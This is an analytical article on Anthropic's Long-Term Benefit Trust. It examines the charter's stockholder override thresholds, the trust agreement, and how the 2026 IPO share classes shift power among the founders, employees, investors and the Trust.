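One such limit is the fiduciary duty to stockholders, which, as Israel told TIME, also binds the Trust's directors. Because Anthropic is a PBC, they could probably defend delaying a model that had failed a safety test, but it would be much harder to defend a vote to give away the company's technology without considering what stockholders would lose.

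The public has no known way to sue directors who neglect the mission, so a Trust-elected director faces less legal risk for doing too little for safety than for doing too much.

### What the override required

Amodei did not tell Patel, in either passage about the Trust, that stockholders could rewrite its rules. Anthropic disclosed this a month later and called it a "failsafe" in case the structure had unforeseen flaws. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised the company on its early governance, expressed a similar worry to TIME, saying that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work."

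Anthropic did not publish the size of the vote required. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and quoted the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To amend the charter's provisions on the Trust, Anthropic needed stockholders' approval, either in separate votes among three groups of stockholders or in a single vote of all the voting stock.

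| Route | Votes counted | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Single vote | All voting stock, excluding Class T | 75% | 85% |

Preferred stock is what venture investors usually buy, and Series A was an early funding round. Non-voting preferred stock did not count in either route. The single vote also excluded the Trust's own Class T stock, so the trustees could not use that stock to defend themselves.

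The often-repeated 85% figure is therefore correct only for the single vote since November 2025, and separate votes could succeed with far less support. Suppose that, of every 100 votes, the founders held 30, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 40 and everyone else 20. Separate votes would need 22.5 from the founders, 5 from Series A and 30 from the other preferred investors, or 57.5 in all. A single vote would need 85. The founders could block either route if they voted together, because separate votes would need most of their support and any group holding more than 15% of the votes can block a single vote.

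The thresholds rose a year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date on which the Trust gained its third seat. According to the definition a reader quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, this was to be the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. It fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March of that year. During the first year that the Trust could elect a board majority, stockholders needed only a bare majority in each of the three groups.

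That seems inconsistent with Anthropic's announcement, which had described "sufficiently large supermajorities" that would increase as the Trust's power phased in. Stein-Perlman thought the wording would be "odd and misleading" if it described the charter, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

The board also had to approve such an amendment by at least 75%. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. This protection was strong, but it depended on the trustees filling their seats. From November 2024 to May 2025, the board had four directors, only one of whom the trustees had elected. If the rule counted sitting directors rather than seats, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have given the board's approval without the Trust's director.

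### Charter or trust agreement

Sources disagree about which document contains the override. TIME found it in the incorporation documents but described it as a caveat to the agreement governing the Trust. Stein-Perlman found the thresholds in the charter, along with clauses that seemed to contradict them. As he read those clauses, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not disempower the Trust before then. He called this reading "crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood something.

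loops reached a similar conclusion from the version amended in September 2026. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes, and loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Any mechanism for dismantling it therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

These accounts are consistent if the charter and the trust agreement cover different things. Morley and colleagues explained that the charter gives Class T stock its powers, while the Trust has its own internal rules. Stockholders who cannot abolish the stock might still be able to change the rules for the people who control it. The 75% board vote protected only the charter, so it would not necessarily stop them, and the 85% threshold may not have applied to the trust agreement either.

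The charter also gave details about advance notice that Anthropic had not disclosed. From July 2024, the company had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. That is very little time for trustees who may first need to find a new director. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a trigger of 2%, but admitted he did not know what that would cost the company. loops found that Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

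### Why Amazon and Google had no vote

Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, and Stein-Perlman worried that a few large investors could easily form a supermajority. Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google could not do so because neither owned voting shares. They could not elect directors, and their shares did not count in a vote on the Trust's rules. The same was true of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought.

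Israel's answer addresses the override, but when large investors have no votes, the remaining stockholders can reach 85% of the voting stock while owning a much smaller share of the company.

Amodei's "worlds apart" comparison with Microsoft's deal was about money, and the contrast in size is fair. But votes had not decided the outcome at OpenAI either. Microsoft helped reverse the board's decision even though that board was not accountable to shareholders.

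### The argument that the Trust was powerless

In his original post on AI Lab Watch in May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that the public evidence was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to prove that the Trust was powerless. Stockholders might never need to hold a vote, since trustees who expected to lose one could decide not to provoke it.

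He also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the percentages might be embarrassing, since he thought publishing them would otherwise have had little downside for the company. He suggested that Anthropic could instead let an auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion. He objected to the secrecy, not to other groups having some power over the trustees, who might themselves act illegitimately.

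One reader replied that few boards are very effective and that outsiders often can't tell which ones are, so people should expect little of such structures until they see strong evidence. Another distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is "ineffective in practice". Publishing the override's terms would help with the design problem, but it wouldn't show whether the trustees were willing to confront management.

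The charter eased some of Stein-Perlman's concerns. He found no major problems in it and called this "a small positive update", but warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole. In later comments, he said someone independent of Anthropic had told him that the clause letting the company and long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this. He also tentatively came to think that the override thresholds were "super reasonable", though he could not work out who held which voting shares.

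He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and promise to promptly announce major changes to the Trust. Another reader pointed to a separate voting agreement and wondered whether it let anyone direct how the Trust voted its stock. loops was still asking for both agreements on 7 October 2026. Nineteen days later, Anthropic included the trust agreement as an exhibit to its registration statement, more than two years after Stein-Perlman first asked for it.

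### The share classes in the 2026 filing

That filing also changed the balance of power among stockholders. The structure has five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic set out their voting rights on the cover page:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
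|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who fill a majority of board seats |
| F | The Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |

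Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial claim on the company. Partners who hold Class N shares have no vote, much as Israel had described for Amazon and Google, though the cover page does not name the holders. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which give the buyer a vote.

The Founder LLC's initial members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It decides by majority, so any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they could not change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

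The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to a source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With ordinary shares, he would have had little influence over stockholder votes.

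Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November and expected to complete the sale two days later. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had planned to issue the founders' share immediately before completion and to authorise the employees' stock on completion. It had also amended the filing on 2 November, but CNBC's account of that amendment, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, concerned revenue and losses rather than voting rights. The October terms are therefore the best available guide to the current structure, though a later amendment could have changed them.

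### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through their Class F share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The filing's cover page supports part of this. The founders' 50.1% counts in elections for every director except those the Trust chooses, so they can't use it to vote out the Trust's directors.

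Suppose the directors chosen by the trustees are about to replace Amodei because he wants to release a model they consider unsafe, and four of the seven co-founders decide to stop them. In a general stockholder vote, the four would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other voter opposed them. But in a board election they could choose at most the minority of directors, and the Trust's majority could still dismiss Amodei.

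To keep him, the founders would have to change the Trust's powers, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would need employees' support to do that. Suppose, for illustration, that the change required the Founder LLC's approval and two-thirds of the employees' votes. If 3,000 employees voted, four founders and 2,000 employees could overrule the Trust without the support of any trustee or outside investor.

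Two details of the filing fit this reading. Employees receive a class of stock with votes but no financial value, which makes sense only if Anthropic expects those votes to decide something. KSL also reported that the company had planned for the possibility that Class T stock "goes away", in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible, but neither detail proves that employees vote on the Trust's powers, because the cover page does not list the "limited matters" they can vote on.

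His claim that the founders will largely run the company is more of a prediction. The Trust still elects most of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The founders would prevail only if they could change the Trust's powers before its directors acted, or if the trustees backed down because they expected to lose. In 2024, Stein-Perlman made the same argument about trustees backing down, but with investors in place of founders and employees.

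### Protection from investors, or from the Trust

There is a good case for giving the founders this power. A company that sells shares to the public can no longer choose all its investors, and some of the new ones may want faster returns. Popular AI (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the arrangement could protect long-term research from such demands. It may also protect the Trust, because if changing the Trust's powers requires the founders' consent, outside investors can't get rid of it on their own, however many Class A shares they buy.

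However, Popular AI noted that the structure concentrates authority in a small group. Amodei belongs to that group and is also the executive the board is supposed to supervise. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust can restrain him only as long as too few of his co-founders and employees want to remove that restraint. They would not always side with him, and some might care more about safety than an outside investor would. But they might also rally to him, as OpenAI's staff did to Altman.

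The Trust's power to elect most of the board has also loosened another check on management. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reported that the company was using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The founders' power may not last as long as the company. Once most of them have left and the Class F stock no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. If so, it would have more power after Amodei and most of his co-founders had left than while they were in charge.
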